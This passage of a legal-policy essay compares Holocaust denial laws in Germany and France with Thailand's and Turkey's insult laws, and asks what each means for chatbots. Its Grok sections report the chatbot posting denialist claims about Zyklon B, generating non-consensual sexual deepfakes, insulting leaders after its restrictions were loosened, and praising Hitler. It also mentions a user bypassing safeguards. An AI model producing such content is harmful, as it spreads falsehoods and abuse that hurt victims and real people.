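The Federal Constitutional Court (2009) largely agreed with him about what the law did. The Basic Law normally lets only "general laws" restrict opinions, meaning laws that protect something like honour or safety no matter which opinion threatens it. The court described this neutrality as a kind of "blindness" towards the people the law is applied to. Section 130(4) lacks this neutrality because it applies only to people who take a certain position on National Socialism, and because parliament wrote it in response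 to far-right marches, including the ones for Hess.

But the court upheld the law by recognising an unwritten exception to the ban on laws against particular opinions. It reasoned that Nazi rule had caused unique suffering and that the founders of the Federal Republic had designed the new state as its "antithesis". For these reasons, the court held, praising Nazi rule in Germany has effects that general laws can't fully address. It said the exception does not apply to other conflicts.

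The same decision rejects the idea that the constitution contains a general principle against Nazism. The state may restrict an opinion only when it turns into a danger to other people, for example by threatening them or lowering the inhibitions of people who might attack them. The judgment therefore leaves a lot legal:

- calling for an end to the constitutional order;
- spreading far-right or even Nazi ideas as such;
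- interpreting the history of the Nazi period wrongly and offensively;
- praising individual Nazi-era policies, or even a leading Nazi as an individual, without approving of the regime's crimes.

Other laws still restrict some of this activity, such as the use of Nazi symbols. But the court wrote that citizens have no legal duty to share the values on which the constitution rests. China's rule is nearly the opposite, since it imposes a duty to uphold the Core Socialist Values.

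### Prison for denial, but no conviction for playing down

On 22 June 2018, the same three judges decided two complaints about section 130(3). One came from Ursula Haverbeck, who was 89 and had several earlier convictions. She had published articles claiming that mass gassing at Auschwitz was impossible and that the camp existed to keep prisoners fit for work in the arms industry. A court had sentenced her to two years in prison without parole.

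The Federal Constitutional Court (2018) let Haverbeck's sentence stand. Most of what she wrote was deliberately false factual claims, which the constitution does not protect. For the rest, the court held that denying the genocide usually disturbs the public peace because, given German history, it can only serve to make the crimes seem acceptable and can turn sympathetic listeners against the people who supposedly invented them. Her articles illustrated the danger. In them, she repeatedly demanded that representatives of Germany's Jews correct the record and warned that Jews could otherwise face their doom.

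The other complaint came from a man who had posted a recording on his website and YouTube channel of someone else attacking an exhibition about the German army's crimes. The speaker accused the exhibition's organisers of manipulating photographs, claimed that some people had followed the SS into the concentration camps voluntarily, and accused survivors of making money from lectures about the killings. A regional court had fined the man who posted the recording €3,000 for playing down Nazi crimes.

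This time the Federal Constitutional Court (2018) overturned the conviction and sent the case back. Unlike denying or approving of the Holocaust, playing it down does not by itself show that a statement endangers the peace, so a court must establish the danger separately. The lower court had mainly found that the recording undermined trust in the law and expressed contempt. That amounted to "poisoning of the public mind", which is not a ground for punishment. The constitution also protects repugnant and deliberately provocative statements with no scientific basis, and the judges wanted people to answer them in public debate.

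The case also shows how easily false and true claims mix. The exhibition's organisers had withdrawn it for revision in 1999 after historians found that some photographs were wrongly captioned. A court that punished the recording for its overall slant would have punished a partly justified complaint along with the offensive claims.

The judges didn't object to the regional court's view that the man was responsible for another person's words on his website. A company might face a similar argument if its chatbot posts on the company's platform, although no other person decided to say what the chatbot posted.

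The line between denial and playing down remains hard to draw. *Corona-Kritiker auf Abwegen* concerns a critic of pandemic policy who published an image comparing a possible vaccination requirement to the Holocaust. Germany's highest criminal court has upheld a conviction for playing down the Holocaust with an image of this kind. Such a comparison can insult the victims, but it also attacks the government's health policy. The defendant could have condemned compulsory vaccination in any other terms without violating section 130, so the law protected the memory of the genocide and not the policy. Still, a provider that trained a German chatbot to avoid every such comparison would also remove some political criticism.

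### Human rights bodies disagree

The European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR) has treated the Holocaust differently from other atrocities in two judgments. *Pastörs v. Germany* (2019) concerned a speech that Udo Pastörs, an NPD member of a German state parliament, gave there in 2010, the day after Holocaust Remembrance Day. He spoke of the "so-called Holocaust" and suggested that others were exploiting it for political and commercial gain. A German court gave him an eight-month suspended sentence for defaming Jews and violating the memory of the dead. The ECtHR rejected his free speech complaint as clearly unfounded, finding that he had deliberately lied to defame Jews. It did not rule on section 130(3), because he had been convicted of other offences.

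In *Perinçek v. Switzerland* (2015), by contrast, the ECtHR's Grand Chamber found by ten votes to seven that Switzerland had violated the speaker's freedom of expression. A Swiss court had fined Doğu Perinçek, a Turkish politician, for calling the Armenian genocide an "international lie" at public events in Switzerland. In the majority's view, he had not called for hatred of Armenians, and Switzerland had no direct link to the killings of 1915 and no serious tension between its Turkish and Armenian residents.

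The majority said Holocaust denial was different because, in countries that went through Nazi rule, it always implies an anti-democratic and antisemitic ideology, even when it looks like impartial research. This justification is close to the idea of cultural localization, since it depends more on the effect of the words in a particular country than on how well historians have established the facts. The same false sentence may be dangerous in Germany but merely offensive in a country with a different history. The EU decision behind Germany's 2022 extension also accepts that member states' cultural and legal traditions are too different for uniform criminal laws.

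The objection to this reasoning is that it gives more weight to a country's connection to a crime than to the connection of the people who live there. An Armenian in Geneva may feel threatened by denial of the Armenian genocide regardless of what Switzerland did in 1915. The seven dissenting judges saw no good reason to protect the victims of one genocide and not those of another.

The United Nations Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, considered the Gayssot Act in *Faurisson v. France* (1996). Robert Faurisson, a former literature professor, had said in a magazine interview that the Nazi gas chambers were a myth, and French courts fined him. The Committee accepted the conviction because his statements could strengthen antisemitism and the Jewish community had a right to live without fear of it. But it said that applying the law in other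 circumstances might violate the treaty. Two members, Elizabeth Evatt and David Kretzmer, wrote separately that the act's wording was broad enough to forbid honest research into matters the Nuremberg tribunal had decided.

In 2011, the Committee opposed such laws more strongly. Paragraph 49 of its *General Comment No. 34*, which interprets the treaty's article on free expression, says that laws punishing opinions about historical facts are incompatible with the treaty. It adds that the treaty doesn't permit a general ban on mistaken opinions or wrong interpretations of past events. Such comments carry considerable weight with states but are not legally binding.

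A German lawyer could reply that paragraph 49 refers to opinions, while denial is a false factual claim. That argument might justify much of section 130(3), but not section 130(4), because approval is plainly an opinion. Germany would have to justify section 130(4) by the danger to living people. The Committee cites *Faurisson* in a footnote to paragraph 49 but does not say whether it still considers that decision correct.

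### What a ban costs, and whom it protects

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin opposed laws against Holocaust denial, though he had no doubt that the Holocaust happened. In his foreword to *Extreme Speech and Democracy* (2009), he argued that a majority may force its laws on people who disagree only if those people had a fair chance to influence the decision, by speaking as well as voting. A state that silences racists therefore weakens its right to make them obey laws against racial discrimination. In *The Right to Ridicule* (2006), he applied this argument to Holocaust denial. Muslims angry about Danish cartoons of Muhammad had pointed out that Europe punished denial while defending the right to mock their prophet. Dworkin thought they had a point, and concluded that Europe should repeal its denial laws instead of adding more bans.

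The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defends hate speech laws in *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012). He argues that members of vulnerable groups need assurance in everyday life that others will treat them as members of society in good standing, and that these laws protect it. A family that passes hateful posters on the way to school loses some of this assurance, even if nobody attacks them. Waldron distinguishes this harm from offence, which he thinks the law should not prevent.

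Waldron also answers Dworkin, arguing that legitimacy comes in degrees and that a ban reduces it only slightly if opponents of the discrimination laws can still make their case in less vicious terms. Many hate speech laws allow this.

Denial fits this answer less well than other hate speech. Someone who opposes immigration can say so without calling immigrants vermin, but someone who sincerely believes that the gas chambers are a myth has no milder way to say so that section 130(3) permits. But the ban rules out few arguments about legislation. A denier can still campaign against immigration, reparations or the constitution, and against section 130 itself.

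The current American government has taken the free speech side of this dispute. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the Munich Security Conference that free speech was in retreat in Europe, and cited German police raids over anti-feminist comments online. That August, the State Department's annual human rights report listed both restrictions on free expression and antisemitic crimes among Germany's significant problems. In December, the department barred several Europeans who work on online speech from entering the United States. They included the leaders of HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse.

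These complaints are mostly about insults and platform regulation, so they don't show much about denial laws. American courts would strike down denial laws too, because the First Amendment protects even deliberate lies about history in most circumstances. An American who considers every such law illegitimate can consistently object to Germany's. But that is an objection to punishing speech at all, and it doesn't establish that Germany is imposing an ideology.

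### Grok's posts about Auschwitz

The French investigation of X began in January 2025, after a member of parliament reported that biased algorithms were probably distorting what users saw. The investigation had nothing to do with the Holocaust. In July, X called it politically motivated.

In November 2025, Grok wrote in a widely shared French post that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau were designed for "disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus", according to NDTV's *French Prosecutors Seek Charges Against Elon Musk's X Over Child Abuse Content*. The SS used Zyklon B, a pesticide, to murder people there, and deniers have long claimed that it was used only to kill lice. French ministers reported the content to the authorities as "manifestly illicit", and rights groups filed complaints. The Paris prosecutor's office then added the posts to its existing investigation, according to The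 Independent's *Grok investigated over ‘Holocaust denial content’*. Grok later posted that its answer had been wrong and pointed to the evidence that more than a million people were murdered in the gas chambers.

In early January 2026, two members of parliament alerted prosecutors to thousands of sexual deepfakes, fake images of real people that Grok had made without their consent. Prosecutors added these to their investigation and noted that the offence carries up to two years in prison and a €60,000 fine, according to itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*. The two-year maximum is twice the longest prison term for denial, so the heavier penalty in this investigation applies to sexual deepfakes rather than to a historical viewpoint.

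On 3 February, investigators searched X's Paris offices. Prosecutors asked Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to attend voluntary interviews on 20 April, but neither attended. The prosecutors said they aimed to ensure that X "complies with French law", according to Global News' *Police raid, search X office in Paris, summon Elon Musk for questioning* (2026). X's French lawyer declined to comment. Musk called the measures a political attack. Gândul's *„Înapoiați mintal”. Elon Musk îi jignește pe procurorii francezi* reports that he insulted the prosecutors in French on X in March.

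In early May 2026, the prosecutor opened a judicial investigation, which put investigating judges in charge. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that the prosecutor asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies, including X and xAI, under formal investigation. Under French law, being placed under formal investigation means that the judges see serious or consistent evidence against someone, not that the person has been convicted.

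Besides the denial posts, the allegations include complicity in possessing and spreading sexual images of children, unlawful collection of personal data, and manipulation of an automated data system. Any of these could have led to the search of X's offices, so the search doesn't show how far France would go to enforce its denial law.

Musk has more reason to be suspicious of the investigation into how his platform ranks political posts, because such an investigation could serve a government that dislikes what the platform promotes. Prosecuting posts about Zyklon B would not protect any minister from criticism. The ministers' role in reporting those posts gives his complaint some support, but judges who do not answer to the justice minister now lead the case.

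It is also unclear who committed the offence, if anyone did. Denial laws assume that a person decided to make the claim, and the German court stressed that Haverbeck had lied deliberately. A language model has no criminal responsibility, and probably nobody at xAI chose the sentence about typhus, which may be why prosecutors allege complicity. xAI has blamed users in other cases. In July 2026 it sued a man it accused of bypassing Grok's safeguards to make illegal images, according to Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026). That lawsuit doesn't concern the Auschwitz posts, and it is harder to blame a user for an answer that a chatbot gave in public without being tricked.

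Grok's output also led to a civil case in Germany. In September 2025, a Hamburg court ordered xAI to stop spreading Grok's false claim that Campact, a campaign group, received taxpayers' money. The court treated the chatbot's statement on X as the company's own. The case concerned the group's reputation, and nobody risked prison.

To satisfy the French denial law, xAI would need to stop Grok from publicly denying established Nazi crimes, but it wouldn't need to submit the model for approval. This law also doesn't stop Grok from insulting the president, which is a matter for laws against insulting heads of state. In 1994 the German court allowed a restriction in advance, but it applied to one meeting with a known denier, and the judges required a high probability that someone would commit a crime there. Neither country tests every chatbot's knowledge of the Holocaust before release.

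### Does the law protect a founding doctrine?

Someone could accept all this and still think these laws are ideological, because the definition of ideological control covers doctrines as well as rulers. The German Constitutional Court described the Federal Republic as the antithesis of Nazi rule and called praise for that rule an attack on the "internal identity of the community". A state that punishes attacks on its identity appears to be protecting a founding doctrine, even if people may criticize every politician in office.

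This objection is strongest against section 130(4). The law punishes a value judgment, and the court upheld it by pointing to how Germans founded their state. The judges tried to limit the exception to a single historical case, but the limit is itself a judgment about German history that a critic can reject.

The objection is weaker against the ban on denial. Historians in many countries have found that Nazi Germany murdered about six million Jews, and this would be true even if the Federal Republic had never existed. A state that wanted to shield its founding doctrine would also start by banning attacks on the doctrine itself, yet Germans may argue for abolishing the constitution, and they may criticize the denial law too. The parliament's own research service cites an August 2025 article in the magazine *Cicero* whose title states that the incitement section does not fit a liberal democracy.

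A German can also tell a pollster, without breaking section 130(3), that it should be repealed. Surveys about the law can therefore still show whether it suits the people who live under it, unlike surveys about the rules that protect China's ruling party.

Germany and France make Holocaust denial a crime, but they lack most of what would make such a law a sign of ideological control. A prison term for speech about history is weak evidence of that control, even when it targets one view, because a state can adopt it to protect living people from a specific hatred that has a history in that country.

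The conclusion doesn't depend entirely on accepting that defence. Suppose that, in the invented example of 40 states, a critic reclassifies Germany and France as controlling. The share that punishes some political or historical speech then changes from 18 of 20 to 20 of 22 among controlling states, and from 12 of 20 to 10 of 18 among the others. The likelihood ratio rises only from 1.5 to about 1.6, so finding such a law would raise a 50% estimate of control to 62% instead of 60%. To make these laws much stronger evidence of control, the critic would also have to reclassify most of the remaining non-controlling states that have them, and would need a reason besides the penalties themselves.

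## What do laws against insulting a king or president show?

Germany's ban on Holocaust denial leaves every politician in office open to criticism. Section 112 of Thailand's Criminal Code protects the head of state, so it comes much closer to ideological control, which by definition includes shielding rulers. But Thai officials say the law expresses the country's culture, and they have better evidence for this than most governments could offer.

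### What section 112 forbids

The section makes it a crime to defame, insult or threaten the king, the queen, the heir apparent or the regent. The penalty is three to fifteen years in prison for each count, and courts can treat every social media post as a separate count.

*The unsayable* (2026), a report by the International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH), describes Mongkhon Thirakot's case as the most extreme. In January 2024, a Thai court sentenced him to 50 years for 25 Facebook posts, which included clips from an American comedy show and a BBC documentary about the monarchy. The Supreme Court reduced the sentence to 46 years in December 2025. FIDH's *Universal Periodic Review (UPR)* (2026), a submission to the United Nations, explains this total as two years for each of 23 posts. Two years is below the legal minimum because Thai courts can shorten sentences for mitigating circumstances.

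Anyone can report an insult to the police, so the king doesn't have to complain or even know about the case. Private complainants started 82 of the 135 cases that FIDH counted between March 2022 and March 2026.

Truth is no defence under section 112, Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy. The country's ordinary defamation law makes exceptions for fair criticism and for some true statements, but section 112 has neither exception. Courts have also refused to order the release of travel records and royal budgets that defendants wanted to use as evidence.

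In February 2026 Thailand's Supreme Court upheld a sentence of three years and four months for a man who had commented on the death of King Rama VIII, who was found shot in 1946. He had asked whether the three people executed over the death were innocent. Section 112 lists only living royals, but the court held that it also protects former kings. Like the German denial law, this ruling lets the state punish a claim about history. But Germany's ban depends on overwhelming proof that the claim is false, while a Thai court can convict someone without deciding whether the three were guilty.

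Section 14 of the Computer Crimes Act sets a penalty of up to five years in prison for uploading or forwarding material that breaks the Criminal Code's national security chapter. That chapter includes section 112, the lèse-majesté law, so a single post can break both laws. Prosecutors charged both offences in about 60% of lèse-majesté cases between November 2020 and July 2026.

The act also covers service providers that knowingly allow such material. In 2012 a Bangkok court gave Chiranuch Premchaiporn, who ran a web forum for the news site Prachatai, an eight-month suspended sentence for being too slow to delete a reader's comment about the monarchy. Her case may be the closest precedent for a chatbot company, since she was responsible for the service but had not written the comment.

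### How many people Thailand prosecutes

Most of the figures come from Thai Lawyers for Human Rights (TLHR), a legal aid group that defends many of the accused. Its records, which FIDH uses, are minimum counts.

| | May 2014 to July 2018 | November 2020 to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People prosecuted | 169 | 292 |
| People whose cases reached a judgment | 49 | 201 |
| People convicted | 30 | 169 |
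| Share convicted | 61% | 84% |

Courts suspended the sentences of 69 of the 199 people convicted, and 29 people were in custody under section 112 in July 2026. Custody often begins before conviction, since courts rejected 82 of 91 bail applications in the first seven months of 2026. A guilty plea usually halves the sentence, and at least 96 defendants in the later period got a reduction for one, so their pleas are weak evidence of whether they thought they had done wrong.

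One of the defendants is Arnon Nampa, a human rights lawyer who helped to found TLHR. A court convicted him for the twelfth time on 30 October 2026, bringing his total sentence to more than 34 years, according to IBAHRI's *Call on authorities of Thailand to end the judicial harassment* (2026), a statement by four lawyers' organisations. The speech in that case was about the king's alleged interference in constitutional reform, public spending on the monarchy and the law on royal property. These are questions about how a state is run, and a chatbot could hardly explain Thai politics without discussing them.

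Thailand's royal insult law also applies to members of parliament. Reuters' *Thai appeal court halves jail term of lawmaker convicted of royal insult* (2026) reports that in November an appeals court reduced opposition MP Rukchanok Srinork's sentence for a 2021 post from six years to three. Voters had re-elected her in February.

### Does Thailand count as a democracy?

If Thailand were as democratic as Germany, section 112 would be strong evidence that harsh penalties for political speech can exist without ideological control.

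Thai elections are competitive. In February 2026 the conservative Bhumjaithai party won 192 of the 500 seats in the lower house and the reformist People's Party won 120, according to Thai Lawyers for Human Rights (2026). Most polls had predicted a different result, which suggests nobody had settled the outcome in advance.

But winning an election does not always bring power. The People's Party's predecessor, Move Forward, promised to loosen section 112 and won the most seats in 2023, with 151. Free Malaysia Today's *Thai reformist politicians face lifetime ban after election loss* (2026) reports that conservative parties and a military-appointed Senate then kept it out of government. Freedom House moved Thailand from "partly free" to "not free" in its 2025 report on political rights and civil liberties.

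The classification greatly affects the value of the evidence. Suppose researchers add Thailand to the invented example of 40 states, and count prison for insulting the king the same as prison for questioning a ruling party's doctrine. The marker's likelihood ratio stays at about 14 if they class Thailand as a controlling state, but falls to about 7 if they class it with the other states.

Freedom House's rating can't settle the matter, because it partly reflects section 112. Freedom House regularly cites prosecutions under the section as one reason for its separate low rating of Thailand's internet freedom. Calling Thailand unfree because of section 112 and then citing the section as typical of unfree states would be circular. The treatment of election winners is more independent evidence, though the courts' later actions against Move Forward also concerned this law. Thailand is best treated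 as a mixed case, which makes it a much weaker counterexample than Germany.

### The cultural defence

Thai authorities say their lèse-majesté law reflects Thais' respect for the monarchy, according to Antena 3's *Avocatul thailandez care a criticat monarhia îmbrăcat în Harry Potter* (2026), which cites the BBC. The legal scholar Borwornsak Uwanno developed this argument in a 2009 essay on lèse-majesté as a distinctive feature of Thai democracy. He held that laws grow out of a society's ethics, and that many Thais feel about the king as they would about a parent, so an insult to him hurts millions of people. On this view, foreigners who see the king only as a politician misunderstand what the law protects.

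There is good evidence that the feeling is real. After King Bhumibol died in 2016, mourners made more than 12 million visits to the Grand Palace in a year. The law did not require anyone to go, and many people queued for hours. The high share of private complaints also fits the cultural defence, since it suggests that much of the demand for prosecutions comes from citizens.

A king could also merit some special protection because, unlike an elected politician, he is supposed to stay out of politics. He can't easily answer or sue a critic without damaging that role, but he can stay out of the dispute if officials act for him. Devlin, the judge who thought a society could use criminal law to defend its shared ideas, would probably have recognised the Thai argument.

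This defence explains why Thailand might have a law against insulting the king. It explains less well why the law has a three-year minimum sentence and no exception for true statements. A person can revere the king and still want to know how much public money the palace receives.

The mourning for Bhumibol also does not show what Thais think of his son, Vajiralongkorn, or of the law against insulting the king. Bhumibol himself said in a 2005 speech that people could criticise him, and that prosecutions under the law ended up causing trouble for the king.

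### A recent penalty for an old custom

The historian David Streckfuss argues in *Truth on Trial in Thailand* (2011) that the modern offence owes more to the modern state, especially military rule, than to ancient custom. The 1908 criminal code set a maximum of seven years in prison for defaming the king. In October 1976, the military seized power on the same day that police and paramilitaries massacred students at Thammasat University in Bangkok. That month the junta issued a decree that more than doubled the maximum and introduced the three-year minimum, and this range still applies.

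Parliament had no part in that increase, and no elected parliament has changed the wording since. In July 2026 campaigners began collecting signatures for a bill to repeal the decree. The bill would keep insulting the king a crime but undo the military's increase in penalties, restoring the seven-year maximum and removing the minimum.

Streckfuss also shows that enforcement rises and falls with political conflict. Thai courts received a few new cases a year in the 1990s, but 478 in 2010, when the government faced mass protests and opposition from supporters of the ousted prime minister Thaksin Shinawatra.

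A royalist could answer that prosecutions rose because insults had increased. This is a reasonable explanation for part of the rise, especially after 2020, when student protesters began to criticise the monarchy openly. It explains less well why prosecutions paused just before those protests. Antena 3 reports that the authorities had stopped applying the law for three years. Prime Minister Prayuth Chan-ocha said in June 2020 that the king had asked them not to use it. In November, with the protests continuing, he announced that the government would enforce every law against the protesters, and prosecutions resumed.

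If Prayuth's account is right, the palace could suspend enforcement of the law, and the government resumed it when it faced a threat. In Thailand, rulers decided when the public's feelings required a prosecution, whereas ordinary people would set the standard under a law that expressed those feelings in Devlin's sense.

The custom also has a political history. King Chulalongkorn abolished compulsory prostration before the monarch in 1873, but it became prominent again under military-backed governments in the twentieth century. Schools and nightly television reports on the royal family then taught several generations to revere the king. Their reverence can be entirely sincere, but under Williams's principle it is unclear how much of it the state can cite in its own defence, since the state also punished people who offered a different view.

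### Measuring opinion when dissent is a crime

Asking Thais what they think would be the most direct test of the cultural defence. In October 2025 a court convicted an activist known as Baipor of lèse-majesté and sentenced her to two years for running a street poll on whether the king's powers should have limits. But in July 2026 a court dismissed a section 112 case over a survey on royal motorcades, Thai Lawyers for Human Rights report, so a pollster can't know beforehand which questions are safe.

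Answering such a question can be dangerous too. In 2020 Tiwagorn Withiton posted a picture of himself in a T-shirt that said "We have lost faith in the monarchy". Police took him to a psychiatric hospital, which held him for ten days, and in 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a six-year sentence over the shirt. He had described his own attitude, as a survey respondent might. When the state punishes one answer, people who hold that view may give a different one to stay safe. This preference falsification makes the remaining answers hard to trust.

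The 2023 election was probably the best available substitute because the ballot was secret. Move Forward, which promised to reform section 112, received about 14 million party-list votes, or 38% of the total. Thai Pakdee, which wanted to extend the section to former kings and more of the royal family, won no seats.

Millions of Thais were willing to vote for a party that wanted a milder law, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the whole nation regards the present one as sacred. But Move Forward also promised to end conscription and break up monopolies, and many people simply wanted the generals out of power, so its 38% of the vote doesn't show that 38% of voters wanted to reform the law. Nor does it show that the other 62% opposed reform.

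### When proposing reform becomes an offence

Move Forward had put its plan before parliament in 2021. The bill would have kept insulting the king a crime but reduced the maximum sentence to one year, removed the minimum, and excused good-faith criticism and true statements in the public interest. Only the Royal Household Bureau could have filed complaints.

In January 2024 Thailand's Constitutional Court ruled that the Move Forward party had used the bill and the campaign promise to try to bring down the country's democratic system under the king, and ordered it to stop campaigning for the change. In August the court dissolved the party and banned its executives from political office for ten years.

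In February 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission accused 44 former Move Forward MPs of a serious ethical breach for sponsoring the bill, and the Supreme Court accepted the case in April. They could be banned from political office for life. The court let the ten still in parliament keep their seats for now, but forbade them to express opinions about the lèse-majesté law, according to Thailand News' *Supreme Court Spares People’s Party Leader and 10 MPs from Suspension* (2026).

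An investigator for the commission conceded in court in August that no law explicitly makes it an offence to propose legislation, according to Political Prisoners in Thailand's *Courts against reform* (2026), a post on a blog that campaigns against the law. The defence, which began calling witnesses on 3 November, argues that MPs were doing their job when they proposed a bill. It has arranged written statements from 13 academics and other experts. Spring News' *โค้งสำคัญคดี 44 สส.ก้าวไกล* (2026) reports that the court wants to finish hearing evidence by March 2027.

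The Constitutional Court did not permanently bar parliament from amending section 112, but Human Rights Watch writes in its *Submission to the Universal Periodic Review of Thailand* (2026) that the law has in practice "essentially become irrevocable". The People's Party left reform out of its 2026 campaign, although ABC Color reports in *El partido reformista tailandés protesta contra las detenciones por lesa majestad* (2026) that the party's supporters still want reform. The rulings therefore removed the one fairly safe way for voters to show whether they wanted a milder law, so the 2026 result can't be read as a vote for or against one.

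These rulings are better evidence of ideological control than Mongkhon's 46-year prison sentence, although nobody went to prison under them. A long sentence could reflect public anger at an insult. Move Forward's bill contained no insult and would have kept insults illegal. The court treated the bill as an attack on the system of government, and so protected both the law and an official account of what the monarchy means to the country from debate. In Germany, by contrast, anyone can campaign to repeal the ban on Holocaust denial.

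### Monarchies with milder laws

If reverence naturally led to heavy penalties, countries that revere their monarchs should have them. Japan is the most useful comparison because its pre-war constitution called the emperor "sacred and inviolable". Insulting him could bring up to five years in prison. When the American occupation authorities wanted to abolish the offence after the Second World War, Prime Minister Shigeru Yoshida asked them to keep it, arguing that the emperor held a special place in Japanese ethics and national life. General Douglas MacArthur refused, and the offence was abolished in 1947.

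Yoshida's argument is very similar to the Thai one, but Japan's monarchy survived without the law. Postwar surveys have repeatedly found that large majorities favour keeping the emperor as a national symbol, and people who disagree can say so without facing prison.

Social taboos and private violence can still restrict speech after a country abolishes the crime of insulting its monarch. In Japan, far-right activists attacked or threatened several critics of the imperial family after the Second World War. In 1990 one of them shot and wounded the mayor of Nagasaki, who had said that Emperor Hirohito bore some responsibility for the war. A Thai royalist might conclude that prosecutions are a more orderly way to deal with public anger, but FIDH describes Thai vigilantes who both threaten people and report them to the police.

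In 2020, the Netherlands reduced its maximum sentence for insulting the king from five years to four months, about the same as the penalty for insulting a police officer. Public support for the monarchy then fell, particularly after the royal family went on holiday to Greece during the pandemic. Pollsters, who could measure and publish the fall without risk, linked it to the holiday, so the milder law is an unlikely cause.

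Cambodia, by contrast, added a specific lèse-majesté offence in 2018, having had none since it restored its monarchy in 1993. Prime Minister Hun Sen's government introduced the offence, punishable by one to five years in prison, a few months after the Supreme Court dissolved the main opposition party. The timing is easier to explain by politics than by increased respect for the king.

Other monarchies have also criticised the Thai law. At a UN review of Thailand's human rights record on 9 November 2026, Norway, Sweden and Denmark recommended reviewing or amending section 112, and Canada wanted Thailand to amend or abolish it, according to Political Prisoners in Thailand's *Article 112 and the UN Human Rights Council* (2026). The Thai government continued to defend the section, according to Thai PBS World's *Thai civil society urging government to enact human rights reforms*.

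These comparisons show that a society can keep a monarch it respects without long prison terms, and that a government can introduce such terms for reasons unrelated to respect. So although Thais may well revere their king more deeply than the Dutch are fond of theirs, that reverence doesn't explain the severity of section 112.

### From Facebook posts to chatbots

Thailand can prosecute someone over AI-generated content about the king without an AI law, because courts have already applied section 112, the royal insult law, to edited pictures. In June 2023 a woman received 18 months in prison for posting an image of the king changing the seasonal robes of a sacred Buddha statue, which was shown in an evening gown from a princess's fashion label. The court would have had no reason to decide differently if the gown had been AI-generated.

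FIDH sorts the 320 cases between November 2020 and July 2026 into online expression, art and symbolic acts, speeches at protests, and a small remainder. It has no separate category for AI, so the figures don't show how many cases, if any, involved a chatbot or an image generator. Separate AI rules have developed more slowly. In 2025, Thailand's digital agency consulted the public on principles for an AI law. The principles followed a risk-based approach similar to the EU's.

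Deciding who had committed the offence would also be difficult. In April 2025 police charged Paul Chambers, an American academic in Thailand, over the blurb for an online seminar on the king's role in military appointments, although he had not written it and an institute in Singapore had published it. Prosecutors dropped the case, but only after he had spent time in custody and lost his visa. A company could not safely assume that Thai police would leave it alone just because a model had generated the words.

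Most of the pressure on companies does not involve a trial. Meta restricted at least 12,030 items on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the second half of 2025 after the Thai government reported violations of section 112. Similar caution may influence AI companies, since the Oversight Board found that several leading chatbots were less willing to criticise the Thai king than to criticise some other heads of state. Thai developers have more reason to be careful because Thai police can arrest their staff. Some of them, including the bank-owned SCB 10X, which makes the Typhoon models, publish their models' weights, so researchers abroad can test how these models discuss the monarchy.

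### Turkey's action against Grok

Turkey has taken legal action directly against a chatbot's output. In early July 2025, Grok's developers relaxed its restrictions, and users began asking it provocative questions in Turkish. It replied with vulgar insults about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the country's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk and the Prophet Muhammad, according to Bianet's *Turkish court orders ban on Grok over profane responses*.

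The Ankara chief prosecutor opened a criminal inquiry. Insulting the president carries one to four years in prison in Turkey. A separate 1951 law protects Atatürk's memory, and publicly denigrating religious values is also an offence.

On 9 July a court, the Ankara 7th Criminal Judgeship of Peace, blocked about 50 of Grok's posts on X. The order was based on Article 8/A of Law No. 5651, Turkey's internet law, which allows blocking to protect national security and public order, and did not depend on the insult laws. X deleted some of the posts and hid others from users in Turkey, according to Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok's X account*. The chatbot remained available and nobody enforced a nationwide ban, so early reports of one were misleading.

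xAI reversed the change to Grok's restrictions. Turkey can't take all the credit for this, since Grok had also praised Adolf Hitler that week and caused outrage in several countries. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) quotes a statement on Grok's account that xAI had acted to "ban hate speech", which suggests that the company itself considered some of the output unacceptable.

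In September another court ordered Grok's entire X account blocked, again for national security and public order. X did not comply. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds* (2026) reports that the order was still unenforced about a year later. It also describes four smaller cases collected by Expression Interrupted, a press freedom project.

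| Date | What the order covered | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 4 posts | A deputy minister's relative who allegedly got a state job without the required exam | Blocked |
| July 2025 | About 50 posts | Insults to Erdoğan, Atatürk and religious values | Deleted, or hidden in Turkey |
| September 2025 | Grok's whole X account | National security and public order, with no subject reported | Not enforced |
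| December 2025 | 3 posts | Alleged stock market manipulation involving a deputy minister | Blocked |
| March 2026 | 3 posts | An academic appointment at a university named after Erdoğan | Blocked |
| August 2026 | 2 posts | Alleged fake diplomas at a university linked to the wife of an MP allied with Erdoğan | Blocked |

If the February date is right, Turkey had already blocked Grok posts before the July order, which news reports at the time called the first such block. The smaller cases matter mainly because they concern possible misconduct by powerful or well-connected people, and none of the reported subjects is an obscenity or an insult to religion. Some of the allegations may be false, but Turkey could deal with that through ordinary defamation law, where the facts would matter. Blocking them on national security grounds shields officials from questions that voters have good reason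 to ask.

A cultural defence of the July order is much more plausible. Plenty of Turks who would never vote for Erdoğan dislike obscenities about Muhammad or Atatürk, and a company adapting a chatbot to Turkey might avoid them without a court order. This defence is harder to extend to the president, because Erdoğan competes for votes and special protection from insults also protects one side in an election. Turkey's Constitutional Court upheld the offence in 2016 because the president represents the state, but the European Court of Human Rights found in *Vedat Şorli v. Turkey* (2021) that giving a head of state such extra protection was incompatible with free expression.

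Insulting the president has been a crime in Turkey since the 1920s, but prosecutions rose sharply after Erdoğan became president in 2014. By the end of 2020, prosecutors had opened about 160,000 investigations and courts had convicted nearly 13,000 people. As in Thailand, enforcement followed the needs of the people in power more than changes in the country's customs.

### One country, two answers

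A restriction can reflect both culture and control. Thai has a special vocabulary for speaking about royalty, and a chatbot that uses it correctly is adapting to the language, just as an Estonian school chatbot adapts to the local curriculum. A chatbot that won't say how much public money the palace receives is protecting a ruler from scrutiny. One that won't write an obscene joke about the king may be both adapting to the culture and protecting the ruler, since many Thai users would find the joke repulsive and those who wouldn't could still be punished for insulting him.

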